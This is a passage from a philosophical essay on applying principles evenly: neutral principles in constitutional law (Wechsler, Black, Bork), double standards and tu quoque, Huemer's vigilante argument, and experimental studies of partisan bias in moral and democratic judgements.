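None of this research could show that John ought to leave the hook alone. People might universalise because the habit helped their ancestors cooperate, and doing so could still be a mistake when nobody else is going to act. If nobody used the test, that wouldn't show it was wrong either, just as common errors in arithmetic don't show that arithmetic is wrong.

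The findings bear on philosophers who appeal to what people already think. Kant believed that ordinary people use his principle all the time, even if they could not state it. Responses to the tour boat case are evidence that many of them are applying a different principle when they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Hooker argues for rule consequentialism on the ground that it fits our considered moral convictions better than rival theories do. The tour boat results are mildly encouraging for him, because participants responded to the welfare of everyone on the lake. But 55 per cent of participants in the repeated-measures study accepted John's act however many others were interested. If their convictions count too, Hooker has to explain why they are mistaken, and he cannot do that just by pointing out that other people disagree with them.

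## Applying political principles whoever gains

In the fishing story, everyone who might copy John wants what he wants, but in politics the people most likely to copy a bad practice are the opponents of whoever began it. If the council licenses its friends' marches and refuses its enemies', those enemies may win the next election and do the same. Lawyers call a principle neutral if officials apply it the same way whichever side benefits. In a stronger sense, a neutral principle favours no side on contested values. Much of the argument about neutrality has come from confusing the two senses.

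### Why be even-handed?

There are at least four arguments that a council member should treat two groups alike, even when she is sure that one group's cause is good and the other's is wicked. The arguments rest on different premises.

The simplest argument for applying political principles whoever gains is that giving a reason in one case commits a council to it in the next. If the council bases a decision about one march on the fact that it blocked the main road, it must give the same weight to that fact when another march blocks the road. This argument relies on hardly any facts about how people will behave, but it assumes that the council owes people a reason. Most of us accept this about courts and licensing bodies, but not usually about voters, who can support whomever they like without explaining themselves.

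A more worldly argument is that power changes hands. Its premises are that the council's opponents will sometimes be in office, that they are more likely to bend the rule if the council has bent it, and that the harm they would then do outweighs what the council gains now. Let g be the gain from bending the rule today, p the chance that the opponents take power, and h the harm if they bend the rule in their turn. Let q₁ be the chance that they do so if the council has bent it, and q₀ the chance that they do so even if it has not. Then bending the rule pays only if:

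- g > p × (q₁ − q₀) × h

Suppose that g is 5, h is 20 and p is one half. If the council's example would raise the chance of retaliation from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 7, which is more than g, and the council should keep to the rule. If it would raise the chance only from 60 to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 2, and the council does better by bending the rule. The argument therefore depends on whether restraint changes what opponents do. It doesn't if they would bend the rule anyway, or if they would never dare to. The argument also gives no reason for restraint to a party that expects never to lose power.

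Even a council that never expects to lose power may want to protect itself from its own bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2014), which studies how people's values affect their factual beliefs, points out that legal decision-makers, unlike sports fans, must be neutral, but warns that they may see the facts in a way that helps groups they have an affinity with, without noticing. A council that judges each march on its merits will probably find its friends' marches safer. It has less room for favouritism if it adopts a rule, such as first come, first served, before it knows who will apply. But this argument holds only if the rule's mistakes will be less serious than the biased decisions it prevents.

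The wording of the rule also matters. "Refuse marches that endanger the public" would not help much, because the council would still have to estimate the danger. Kahan (2011) argues in *Neutral Principles, Motivated Cognition, and Some Problems for Constitutional Law* that the quarrel over the Supreme Court's neutrality persists because people tend to fit their perceptions of the facts to their group's commitments. If he is right, two councils could sincerely apply the same rule to the same march, reach opposite results and accuse each other of cheating, much as partisans do in experiments.

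The last argument is that applying the same rule to everyone gives the losers a reason to accept a decision. A group that is refused a permit has such a reason, apart from fear of the police, only if the refusal rests on more than the winners' wishes. If the rule would also have bound the winners, the losers can at least see that nobody singled them out. This is partly a moral claim about what losers owe and partly a prediction about what they will tolerate, and the prediction may be wrong when the stakes are high. The argument also requires that the rule could really have affected the winners. If only one group has ever wanted to march past the cathedral, a ban on marching there gives that group no assurance that it wasn't singled out.

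### Two meanings of "regardless of outcome"

People who defend applying principles evenly often say that officials should follow a principle regardless of the outcome. They may mean that officials should ignore who wins the case in front of them, or that officials should ignore consequences altogether. An official can ignore who wins and still care about consequences.

Suppose the council expects to make thirty bad decisions in every hundred if it judges each application on its merits, because of haste and favouritism. It expects only twenty if it follows first come, first served, so it adopts that rule. Then the disliked group applies first, and the council believes this is one of the twenty cases where the rule gives a bad result. If it makes an exception whenever it believes this, it is back to judging each case on its merits and can expect thirty bad decisions again. The council chose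 the rule entirely for its consequences, as a rule consequentialist would, and those same consequences are a reason to ignore who benefits today.

The council can write an exception for serious danger into its rule, so it need not allow a march that would cause a riot, but the exception must also cover dangerous marches by its friends. It cannot count a gain for its opponents as one of a march's bad effects. None of the four arguments for even application shows that officials should keep to a rule whatever disaster follows, which is a much stronger view.

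The distinction is harder to apply when the rule is about who should have the power to decide. Schauer (2003), in *Neutrality and Judicial Review*, separates four debates about neutrality. One is whether to design judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws, without regard to its likely results or the judges likely to exercise it. Sherwin (2003), in *Designing Judicial Review*, discusses Schauer's example of liberals who supported aggressive review when Earl Warren was chief justice but criticised the later Court under William Rehnquist for activism. Schauer does not think this shift is necessarily a fault. If courts are instruments for moral and political ends, we may want strong courts at some times and weak ones at others.

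Sherwin replies that people may not be able to switch judicial restraint on and off. Judges probably follow rules because of training, habit and concern for their reputation, and those habits would be hard to rebuild once lost. She also asks who would decide what kind of court an era needs. Both parties could accept the principle "Courts should be strong when their judges are wise", which names nobody, but each would probably consider the judges wise whenever it had appointed most of them.

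### Wechsler's lecture

In *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law*, Wechsler (1959) made the most famous case for courts applying principles evenly. Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, first gave the paper as a lecture at Harvard, where Judge Learned Hand had warned a year earlier that courts were in danger of becoming a "third legislative chamber". Wechsler agreed that constitutional cases force judges to choose between competing values, but he thought they could still act as judges if they gave the right kind of reasons.

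Herbert Wechsler defined a principled decision as one resting on reasons that cover every issue in the case and that "in their generality and their neutrality transcend any immediate result". He wanted judges to test a principle on the other cases it covers, preferably ones where it would help an opposing interest, and to rely on it only if they could accept it there too. This did not require them to ignore consequences. He held critics of the courts to the same standard. If a man disapproves of a decision knowing only that a labour union won, he has to allow that someone with the opposite sympathies, who knows no more, may just as properly approve.

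Wechsler's best example is Benjamin Curtis, who dissented from the Supreme Court's 1857 decision in *Dred Scott*. Curtis maintained that a free Black man could be a citizen and that Congress could forbid slavery in the territories. In 1862 he argued that President Lincoln had no authority to free the slaves in the rebel states by proclamation. The records of his Harvard class call this argument "seemingly adverse" to his dissent. The two opinions concern different powers, those of Congress in a territory and those of a president in a state, so they conflict only if they are judged solely by whether they helped or hindered the freeing of the slaves.

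The Supreme Court had been less consistent about federal power over commerce. It once upheld that power when the government used it against unions, but not when Congress tried to use it to help them. By 1959 the same power supported both the Wagner Act, which protected unions, and the Taft-Hartley Act, which restrained them.

Wechsler asked only courts to give reasons they would apply whoever gained. He accepted that politicians tend to use principles as tools, and he did not think a legislature had to justify its choices with reasons of this kind. If a court could not find adequate reasons for overturning a law, the law had to stand.

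In her 2025 dissent in *Trump v. CASA*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor tested the majority's rule by applying it to a government with different aims. President Trump had issued an order restricting citizenship by birth, and lower courts had blocked the order for everyone in the country, not just for the people who sued. The majority held that federal courts probably have no power to grant more relief than the plaintiffs need. Sotomayor warned that a different administration might try to take guns from law-abiding citizens, or stop people of certain faiths from gathering to worship. She presumably chose these examples to worry conservatives. But the majority's rule passes the same test, since it would equally limit judges who wanted to block a Democratic president's orders, and administrations of both parties had complained about such rulings. The test shows what each side's principle implies, but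 here it does not settle which side is right.

### The difficulty with *Brown*

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools violate the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. Wechsler approved of the result. He thought that this and two other lines of decisions against racial discrimination were the recent decisions most likely to make a lasting contribution to American society. But he could not find a neutral principle that supported the decision in *Brown*.

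The Court had said that separate schools are "inherently unequal", because segregation implies that Black children are inferior and holds back their development. Wechsler thought the decision was poorly supported if it rested on evidence of harm. Expert witnesses disagreed, and they rarely made clear whether white pupils were friendly or hostile in the integrated schools they used for comparison. Wechsler also doubted that a finding about Topeka, Kansas, applied to Clarendon County, South Carolina, which had 2,799 Black pupils and 295 white ones.

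Wechsler therefore supposed that the decision rested on the view that segregation denies equality, in principle, to a group that lacks the political power to decide whether to have it. But then courts would have to examine legislators' motives, which they generally refuse to do, or let a law's validity depend on how the people affected interpret it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld segregated railway carriages, the Court had said that if separation marked Black people as inferior, this was only because they chose to see it that way. Wechsler asked whether the Court had a point. He also asked whether separating the sexes discriminates against women merely because women may be the ones who resent it.

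Wechsler himself suggested that segregation with equal facilities is about freedom of association rather than discrimination, since the state restricts both races in the same way when it stops them from associating. He recalled working on a case in Washington with the Black lawyer Charles Houston, when the two had to go to Union Station to have lunch together, and he believed he had minded this as much as Houston did. But integration forces people to associate when they would rather not. Wechsler asked what neutral principle favours those who want to associate, if the state has to disappoint one group or the other. He would have liked to think there was one, but he confessed that he had "not yet written the opinion".

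### Pollak and Black reply

Louis Pollak, who had helped Thurgood Marshall's team prepare the case, took up the challenge in 1959 and drafted his own opinion. He also answered the worry about evidence by arguing that courts do not ask for proof of harm to each individual when they enforce other constitutional rights. It is hard to see why they should ask for it here. Charles Black (1960), in *The Lawfulness of the Segregation Decisions*, develops this point with examples. A man might lead a better life because the police beat a confession out of him, but nobody would conclude that they had respected his rights.

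Black's own argument has two premises:

1. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to use their laws to put Black people, as such, at a significant disadvantage.
2. Segregation is a massive and intentional use of state law to put Black people at a disadvantage.
3. So segregation violates the Fourteenth Amendment.

He saw that premise 1 needs defence, because every law disadvantages somebody. Licensing laws, for example, disadvantage bad drivers. In most areas of law, then, "equal protection" can only mean equal treatment unless there is a tenable reason for a difference. But he argued that the history of the amendment rules out race as such a reason. Otherwise, a state could stop Black people from marrying or owning property whenever its legislature found a plausible excuse.

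For premise 2, Black relied on what everyone in the South knew. White people had imposed segregation on Black people without their consent and had kept them from voting. The separate facilities were almost never equal. In a Southern town, he said, "Leeville High" meant the white school, and the Black school had some other name. He thought Wechsler's difficulty came from asking whether separation must always amount to discrimination, when the Court only had to judge the system in front of it.

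His strongest evidence is that Southern courts had allowed white people to sue for the humiliation of being put in a railway carriage reserved for Black passengers. Judges who recognised this harm could hardly maintain that Black passengers had invented their own humiliation. This answers *Plessy* much better than the disputed evidence about children's development does.

Black also denied that the two claims about association carry equal weight. Almost any right can be made to look like a conflict of this kind. When a Black family buys a house, for example, a white neighbour may lose the freedom to live in an all-white street. But Black argued that the freedom not to associate with people exists only at home, and that in public we have to put up with anyone who has a right to be there. So the courts must first decide whether Black pupils have a right to attend the school. If they do, a white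 pupil's wish to avoid them is no reason to keep them out.

This reply to Wechsler seems to succeed if he only wanted a principle that courts could apply evenly. Black states his principle as a protection for Black people, but he could have said that no state may use its laws to keep any race in an inferior position, which would also protect a white minority in a state that mistreated it. The broader principle would also apply to the beaches and golf courses to which the Supreme Court had extended *Brown* without giving reasons. It is not neutral between racial equality and white supremacy, but neither is the Fourteenth Amendment.

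### How much neutrality to ask for

A judge could also take a principle from her own politics and apply it consistently. Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale, made this objection in *Neutral Principles and Some First Amendment Problems* (1971). He argued that judges must not only apply principles neutrally but also have neutral grounds for choosing them and for deciding how widely they extend.

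Bork's main example was *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives by appealing to a right of privacy. He compared a married couple who want to use contraceptives to an electricity company that objects to a law against smoke pollution. Each wants something that the majority has forbidden, and he thought the Constitution gave judges no basis for ranking the couple's satisfaction above the company's. He concluded that the majority should have its way where the Constitution does not settle the matter.

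Yet Bork accepted *Brown*. He argued that the Fourteenth Amendment contains a core idea of equality for Black people, but that nobody can know how its framers would have applied it to every kind of inequality. In his view, since a neutral judge cannot choose between kinds of inequality, she has to enforce a general rule against official discrimination.

Bork was right that applying a principle evenly does not settle which principle to choose, but his own method probably does not settle it either. A narrower principle, limited to the inequalities that the framers had in mind, would fit their intentions at least as well, so he needs another reason to prefer the general rule. Letting the majority win whenever the Constitution does not address an issue also favours majorities over individuals. This may be a good theory of democracy, but people who value privacy more highly will not find it neutral.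 Sherwin reports Schauer's view that the interesting and controversial parts of the Constitution are too indeterminate for judges to apply without relying on contestable values. She answers that determinacy comes in degrees, and that judges can at least prefer interpretations that depend less on their own values.

Kent Greenawalt's *The Enduring Significance of Neutral Principles* (1978), by contrast, set a less demanding standard. He had been Wechsler's student and later his colleague, and *Tributes to Kent Greenawalt* (Barbara Aronstein Black, Vincent Blasi and colleagues, 2015) describes the article as a rejoinder to Wechsler's many critics. Greenawalt denied that Wechsler had meant "to assert that judges can be neutral among values" (quoted in Sherwin). On this modest reading, a judge should rely only on reasons that she is willing to follow in the other cases they cover, though the principle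 itself may favour some values over others. She need not foresee every case, as long as she is sincere now and can point to a relevant difference if she later changes course.

Schauer argues that no principle can be neutral in content, because a principle is a reason and every reason reflects some value. The literary theorist Stanley Fish turned this point into a general attack on neutral principles. The modest reading avoids the objection because it doesn't require neutral content, and it is still demanding enough to rule out arguments for results that a judge likes. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing agreements among homeowners not to sell to Black buyers, reasoning that a court's action is the state's action. Wechsler welcomed the result but asked whether the same reasoning would forbid the state to carry out a will that draws a racial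 line, or to remove a trespasser whom a property owner excludes because of race. A judge who would not accept those further restrictions needs a better reason for the decision in *Shelley*.

### When the groups are unequal

Applying a rule evenly can preserve injustice when the people under it are in very different positions. Anatole France joked in 1894 that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Similarly, if the council makes every group pay for the policing of its own march, it may apply the rule without favour, but only wealthy groups will be able to afford to march. An evenly applied rule can also extend past unfairness. If the council has refused the disliked group for decades and now gives groups that marched last year first choice of dates, applying this rule evenly will continue the old favouritism without any further unfair decisions.

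Turner (2013), in *On Neutral and Preferred Principles of Constitutional Law*, argues that Wechsler's principle of free association was not neutral, because it ignored what segregation meant and the difference between including people and excluding them. A white pupil who has to share a classroom loses something he wanted, but a Black pupil whom the law keeps out also learns that the state considers her unfit to sit beside him. Wechsler's rule that a law stands unless a court finds adequate reasons against it is not quite even-handed either, because it favours whoever wrote the law. Southern states had kept most of their Black citizens from taking part in writing these laws.

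This also weakens some of the arguments for even application. A legislature that has taken away its opponents' votes has little reason to hold back for fear that they will do the same to it. The losers have less reason to accept a rule that could never have hurt the winners. A fixed rule does not protect against self-serving judgement if one side's self-serving judgement shaped it. The argument from giving reasons holds up better, because even a very weak group can ask why a railway carriage would humiliate white passengers but not Black ones.

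A defender of even application can say that the problem is the content of these rules. On this view, the council should pay for policing out of taxes, draw lots for dates, and apply those rules to everyone. This is a good answer, and Black's argument has the same form, since he wanted judges to take account of unequal positions under a principle they could apply generally. But a defender who gives this answer concedes that applying a rule evenly does not make the rule just.

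It also leaves open what officials should do while a bad rule is still in force. Wechsler mentions the abolitionists who rescued fugitive slaves and were acquitted by juries despite the evidence. He asks whether they could distinguish their view of federal law from that of South Carolina, which had declared a federal tariff void. They surely could, because slavery is a much graver wrong than a tariff. But all-white juries in the South later used the same freedom to acquit white men who had killed Black people. Wechsler also noticed that some strong admirers of jury trials became less enthusiastic in 1957, when Congress debated a civil rights bill.

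Officials who feel free to bend rules will often bend them for the powerful, so a weak group may do better under a mediocre rule that everyone follows than under case-by-case discretion. This is a claim about likely effects and will not hold everywhere. It does not justify returning an escaped slave, because a law for returning slaves does more harm the more faithfully officials apply it.

In *Parents Involved* (2007), half a century after *Brown*, the Supreme Court divided over what *Brown* had meant. By five votes to four, it struck down plans in Seattle and Louisville that took account of race in assigning some pupils to schools, in order to keep the schools mixed. Turner uses the case to show that the argument over Wechsler's lecture continues. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the state must not sort children by race, whichever race gains. The dissenters thought it perverse to treat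 a plan that brings children together like a law that keeps one race down, and Justice John Paul Stevens quoted Anatole France's remark that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

Judges could evenly apply either the principle that the state may not classify people by race or the principle that it may not keep any race in an inferior position. Both principles condemn the segregated schools of 1954, but they give different answers about Seattle's use of race in assigning students to schools. Nobody can choose between them just by asking whether each side would apply its principle whoever gained, so the justices had to decide what was wrong with segregation.

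## What a double standard proves, and how common double standards are

The justices who disagreed about Seattle's schools could each claim to apply a principle evenly, but politicians often find that claim harder to make. In 2016, after President Obama nominated Merrick Garland to the Supreme Court, the Republican senator Lindsey Graham said that the seat should stay empty until after the election. He promised to take the same position under a Republican president, and invited people to use his words against him. But in 2020 he backed President Trump's nominee less than a month before the election. Joe Biden was not much more consistent. As Bram (2025) recounts in *Elitism versus Populism*, Biden argued in 1992 that the Senate should reject election-year nominations, supported Garland in 2016, and called Trump's appointment in 2020 "rushed and unprecedented".

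Graham's critics could point out that the following claims do not fit together:

1. The Senate ought not to have filled a Supreme Court seat before the 2016 election.
2. The Senate ought to have filled one before the 2020 election.
3. There is no relevant difference between the two cases.

Anyone who accepts the last claim has to give up one of the others, but the charge of inconsistency does not establish which. Perhaps Garland deserved a vote, or the 2020 seat should have waited. If the Senate had followed the same rule in both years, Democrats would probably have filled only one of the seats, since Obama would have filled the first or Biden the second. Many Democrats who called Graham a hypocrite nevertheless thought their party should have had both.

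Graham could also deny that the cases were alike. Republicans said in 2020 that one party now held both the presidency and the Senate, whereas in 2016 the voters had split them between the parties. That might be a relevant difference, because divided government leaves it less clear whom the voters want to choose the next justice. But Graham's promise made no exception for a Republican president with a Republican Senate, so the condition looks like a late addition. Late additions can be sincere, as Bennett allowed, and Bram accepts that there are reasonable arguments for and against election-year appointments. People noticed the reversal only because nearly the same situation arose twice.

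When someone does accept that two cases are alike, they need a substantive principle to decide which verdict to change, as with the council's two marches. A woman who eats pork but thinks it wrong to eat dogs could become consistent by eating both. A friend who argues that she should give up pork instead needs a further premise, such as that it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a meal.

### "You do it too"

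If a former mayor accuses the council of refusing permits to groups it dislikes, and the council answers that she did the same in office, its answer does not justify the refusals. Both she and the council may have acted wrongly, and a visitor who has never held office could make the same accusation. Logicians call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Whataboutism is a broader term for answering a criticism by pointing to some other wrong, whoever committed it. Soviet officials were notorious for answering complaints about repression by asking about lynchings in the American South. The lynchings were atrocities, but they did not make the repression any better.

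The council's answer may still be relevant. If the mayor argues that no official should ever consider a group's message, her own record is a reason to ask whether she believes that, and perhaps whether the principle needs an exception she has not mentioned. Her record also matters if we have to take her word for anything, because someone who minds favouritism only when it hurts her friends may be a poor witness to how dangerous a march was.

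Philosophers disagree about whether hypocrisy also takes away a person's *standing* to blame, meaning her right to criticise and be answered. G. A. Cohen argued in a 2006 essay on who may condemn terrorists that a critic's own conduct can disqualify her from condemning an act, even if the act is as wrong as she says. R. Jay Wallace's reason, given in 2010, is that a hypocrite treats her own interests as more important than other people's, because she protects herself from the unpleasantness of blame while exposing them to it. Macalester Bell replied in 2013 that blame has several purposes, such as showing people that they have done wrong and standing up for a value, and that a hypocrite's blame can serve these purposes perfectly well.

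Wallace and Bell may both be right, because the mayor could wrong the council by blaming it and the council could still have good reason to listen. The group without a permit has an interest in the accusation too, and it has done nothing hypocritical. (Partisans more often excuse their allies than themselves, but Wallace's complaint carries over easily enough, since they give their allies more protection from blame than they give their opponents.)

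Whataboutism also has defenders. If a government condemns torture only when its enemies commit it, its allies' victims get no help, and the principle starts to look like just a way to attack enemies. Critics usually reply that nobody can protest every wrong, and that if wrongdoers could excuse themselves by pointing to others, nobody would be held accountable. Whether the comparison is fair depends largely on what the speaker wants. Someone who says "You did this too, and we should both stop" is asking for one standard. More often, people bring up the other case hoping to end discussion of the first.

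### The vigilante and the state

The American philosopher Michael Huemer built a case against government on a charge of inconsistency. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a village with a vandalism problem. One resident takes a gun, catches some of the vandals and locks them in his basement. He then goes round to his neighbours and demands regular payment for this service, threatening to lock up anyone who refuses. Most of us would condemn him. Yet governments imprison criminals and make everyone pay for it. Put as an argument:

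1. It is wrong for the vigilante to take his neighbours' money by threats, even to pay for something useful.
2. Governments do the same kind of thing when they collect taxes.
3. If an act is wrong for one agent, it is wrong for any other, unless there is a relevant difference between them.
4. None of the proposed differences between governments and private people is good enough.
5. So it is wrong for governments too.

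One reply is that a government has authority, a right to give orders that people have a duty to obey, and the vigilante has none. That would be a relevant difference, but the word "authority" only names it, and Huemer asks what could explain it. He rejects consent, because most people never agreed to be governed and cannot realistically opt out. He also rejects majority voting. If a group of colleagues out for drinks vote that one of them should pay for everybody, the vote gives them no right to make him pay. He takes good consequences more seriously. If a lifeboat is sinking and the passengers refuse to bail, one of them may force the rest to do it, but he may not then make them give money to a friend of his. So Huemer allows coercion that prevents a disaster, and the conclusion above needs that exception, but he denies that this gives governments a general right to be obeyed. He also thinks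 that private arrangements could eventually take over the state's functions.

A better reply comes from Kant's political philosophy. If the vigilante and an accused vandal disagree about what happened, or about who owns the broken fence, the vigilante has no more right to settle the matter than the accused man does. A court can settle it under public rules that also bind the judges, so neither man has to submit to the other's private judgement. This explains why the vigilante acts wrongly even when he has caught the right person. The same test applies to governments, and a regime without fair courts would fail it. Huemer can answer that judges are also people imposing their opinion on someone who never agreed to it. The dispute is then about whether fair procedures can create a right to decide, and the principle that like cases call for like judgements does not help to resolve it.

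We can also change the example to make the vigilante more like a state. Suppose that no police will ever come to the village, and that the vigilante publishes his rules, holds open trials before a jury, submits to the same rules himself and charges people what they can afford. Many who condemned him at first would now object less, which suggests that their original verdict depended partly on what he had left out. Other readers may be more confident that a state may tax people to pay for courts than that every explanation of authority fails. They could conclude that there is a relevant difference which nobody has yet described well. Huemer distrusts such confidence, and cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to. The experiments are a fair reason to trust our respect for authority less,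 but they do not show that it is always misplaced.

### Catching a double standard in an experiment

Graham's critics had to wait four years for a second vacancy, but experimenters can create matching cases whenever they need them. They usually describe the same act to everyone and change only who benefits or suffers. If the verdicts change too, people may be biased, or they may think it matters who benefits or suffers. Most of these experiments also show each participant only one version, so a gap between the groups means that some people would have judged the two versions differently, but it doesn't show which people.

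In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) dealt with both problems unusually well. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter in deciding whether to harm someone for the greater good, and 87 per cent said race was irrelevant. In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save a hundred people. For half of them, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the others, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and the hundred were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students then said whether the act was justified and whether it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number.

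Liberals were more willing to endorse the sacrifice, and the general principle behind it, when the victim was named Chip. More conservative students gave much the same answers in both versions. The same pattern appeared among 176 people who read about an injured man thrown from an overcrowded lifeboat, in versions that differed only in the man's name.

The liberals may have believed that a Black man's life should count for more because of past injustice, which would be a principle they could apply evenly. To test this, Uhlmann and colleagues gave both trolley stories to 38 students, one after the other. The students' two sets of answers were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), and every student denied that race should matter. But liberals who read about Tyrone first opposed both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more favourable to both. On a standardised scale where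 zero is the average, the first group scored −0.45 for Tyrone and −0.51 for Chip, and the second scored 0.19 for each.

The study is small, and some students may just have wanted to look consistent. Still, it is good evidence of bias, because the students rejected the only principle that would have justified the difference. It also illustrates the gap in the logic of the charge. Once the students saw both cases, they judged them alike, but they preserved the bias by applying whichever verdict they had reached first to both.

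A further experiment, with 144 students, found a similar effect among conservatives. They were more willing to accept civilian deaths in Iraq when American forces attacking insurgents killed Iraqis than when insurgents attacking Americans killed American civilians. Liberals showed no reliable difference. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the attackers changed along with the victims. A conservative who thought the American cause just and the insurgents' cause unjust could apply the same principle to both attacks, that only a just cause can excuse such deaths. In a last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic or multicultural words before judging the attacks. The patriotic words made them more accepting of Iraqi deaths, but the result was barely statistically significant, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many effects of this kind.

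### Bending the rules for one's own party

When the subject is elections, Democrats and Republicans may disagree about the rules themselves as well as favouring their own side. It helps to keep these apart. Let S(p, b) be the average support that members of party p give to breaking a rule when party b benefits. Then:

- Favouritism within a party: S(p, own party) − S(p, other party)
- Disagreement between the parties: S(Republicans, neither party) − S(Democrats, neither party)

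*Partisan or Principled?* (Teas 2025) tested for double standards in two experiments with 2,352 people altogether. *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova 2026) describes them. In the first, 980 people read about officials who sharply cut the time allowed for postal voting, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, or vetoed a popular bill from the other party. The act helped the reader's party, hurt it, or had no stated effect on either party. Members of both parties objected less when their own side gained.

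Republicans also objected less than Democrats to the cut in postal voting when neither party gained. That looks like a different principle, or at least a different view of postal voting. An advantage to their own side also swayed Republicans more than it swayed Democrats, which looks like bias. But neither difference appeared in the second experiment, where 1,372 people read about a governor whose funding cuts closed polling stations, or a president who labelled a political group a terrorist organisation to stop its members standing for office. Both parties still favoured their own side, to about the same degree. If Republicans simply cared less about democratic rules, the gap should have appeared there too.

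This favouritism could also rest on a principle. In the first experiment, Republicans rated the violations that helped them as fair, though no more democratic. Some may think parties are entitled to any advantage they can get. But that principle would also apply to Democrats, and Republicans objected more when Democrats gained. A person could avoid the inconsistency by holding that any party with good aims may bend the rules. Like the council's rule that any council may refuse a group it dislikes, this principle refers to no one in particular, and its supporters could apply it sincerely. Few people defend it in public, perhaps because they can see how their opponents would use it.

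Bram put similar questions to local officials, state legislators and members of the public, and all three groups supported proposals more when their own party would gain. Politicians might be expected to be more consistent than voters, since they know the rules and have to live with their opponents. One proposal let the governor appoint the whole committee that draws voting districts, in place of a committee from both parties. Another made it harder for the minority to object to judges. Some participants learned that their own party was in control, and others did not learn which party was. On a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, legislators averaged 0.34 when they did not know who would gain and 0.46 when their own party would. The public went from 0.44 to 0.56. Support among local officials, who judged proposals about local government, rose by about 0.17.

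Most local officials had said, in the abstract, that a majority must respect the rights of the minority. Even when the changes would benefit their own side, legislators were on average slightly against them. Bram never described the other party as in control, so the results show how much more people favour a gain for their own side than a gain for an unknown side. The gap between their own side and the other side could be wider. Only about one in twenty of the legislators he contacted replied, and they may not be typical.

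Some politicians hardly disguise the double standard. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, had long wanted to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills. After Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024, she said she was not campaigning for this now. She said she would have been if Democrats had won, "because we have to show that government can deliver", but that reason applies just as well to a Republican government.

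Outside experiments, opinions also move when the presidency changes hands. Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024), in *It's Not Just Trump*, used American surveys from 2006 to 2021 that asked whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. About 27 per cent of people from the president's party said yes, against 11 per cent from the other party, and the gap was wider when the president's opponents controlled part of Congress. In their own surveys on sixteen ways of weakening democratic norms, average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats between 2020, under Trump, and 2021, under Biden. For governing by executive order, Dolan (2025), in *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions*, reports that Republican support dropped from 71 to 27 per cent, while Democratic support rose from about 30 to 52.

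People may not have been answering the same question each time. When a survey question mentions "the president", most of us probably picture the one in office, and someone who trusts Biden and distrusts Trump has a reason to give them different powers. That is a poor reason for a permanent rule, since the next president will inherit the powers. On a few subjects the parties kept their positions whoever was president. Democrats were more willing to change the size of the Supreme Court in both years, and Republicans were more willing to let candidates reject election results. Whether or not those positions are right, they can't be explained simply by who was in power.

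### Whose speech to punish

Universities have to decide whether to protect everyone from offensive speech under the same rule or to protect some groups more. For *Expression at the edge* (2026), Abramitzky, Grossman and colleagues surveyed 3,065 American students in the summer of 2024, after months of protests over the war in Gaza. In one experiment, a professor said something hostile about white, Black, Jewish, Muslim or transgender people. When he said that the group "play the victim to get special treatment", 34 per cent of students, averaged over all five groups, wanted the university to suspend or dismiss him. When he said the country would be better off without them, the figure was 24 points higher. In another experiment, students said whether they would support a ban on offensive public statements about one particular group. When that group was white people, 29 per cent said they would.

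The researchers also asked students whether rules about offensive speech should depend on the target's identity. About two thirds said they should, because speech against marginalised groups can do more harm. The rest wanted the same rule for everybody. The table shows the extra support, in percentage points, for punishing the professor or for the ban when the target was a minority rather than white people.

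| Target of the speech | Punish the professor: all students | Punish the professor: students who want one rule for everybody | Ban offensive statements: all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | +33 | +22 | +38 |
| Jewish people | +23 | +11 | +33 |
| Muslim people | +22 | about 0 | +36 |
| Transgender people | +13 | about 0 | +30 |

Most students openly believe that the target's identity matters, and they give a reason, so the 33-point gap doesn't show a huge double standard. Abramitzky and colleagues call this view particularism and the opposing one universalism. These labels can mislead, because this particularism has little to do with Dancy's doubts about principles, and both views are universal in Hare's sense. The rule "Give more protection to groups that have suffered discrimination" names no particular group, and a student can apply it to any group that fits. Someone who thinks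 the rule is unfair has to argue against the rule itself, because the students who follow it are being consistent.

The students who wanted one rule for everybody, by contrast, departed from their own principle, because they treated insults to Black and Jewish people more severely than the same insults to white people. They could not easily defend this by saying that the same words did more harm in those cases, because they had just rejected the idea that rules should consider who the target is. Politics seems to explain some of the departures. Right-wing students who wanted one rule were less willing to punish the professor for attacking Muslim or transgender people than for attacking white people, whereas left-wing students who wanted one rule were more willing to punish him for attacking any of the minorities. Students near the centre mostly kept to the single rule. The researchers had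 not planned these comparisons, though the main patterns reappeared in a later sample of adults.

Students in an experiment about hostile statements by a fellow student mostly did not protect Jews or Muslims according to which side they took over Gaza, even though the timing made that seem likely. Whether they sympathised with Israel or the Palestinians, their willingness to suspend or expel the speaker showed no statistically significant difference between attacks on Jews and attacks on Muslims.

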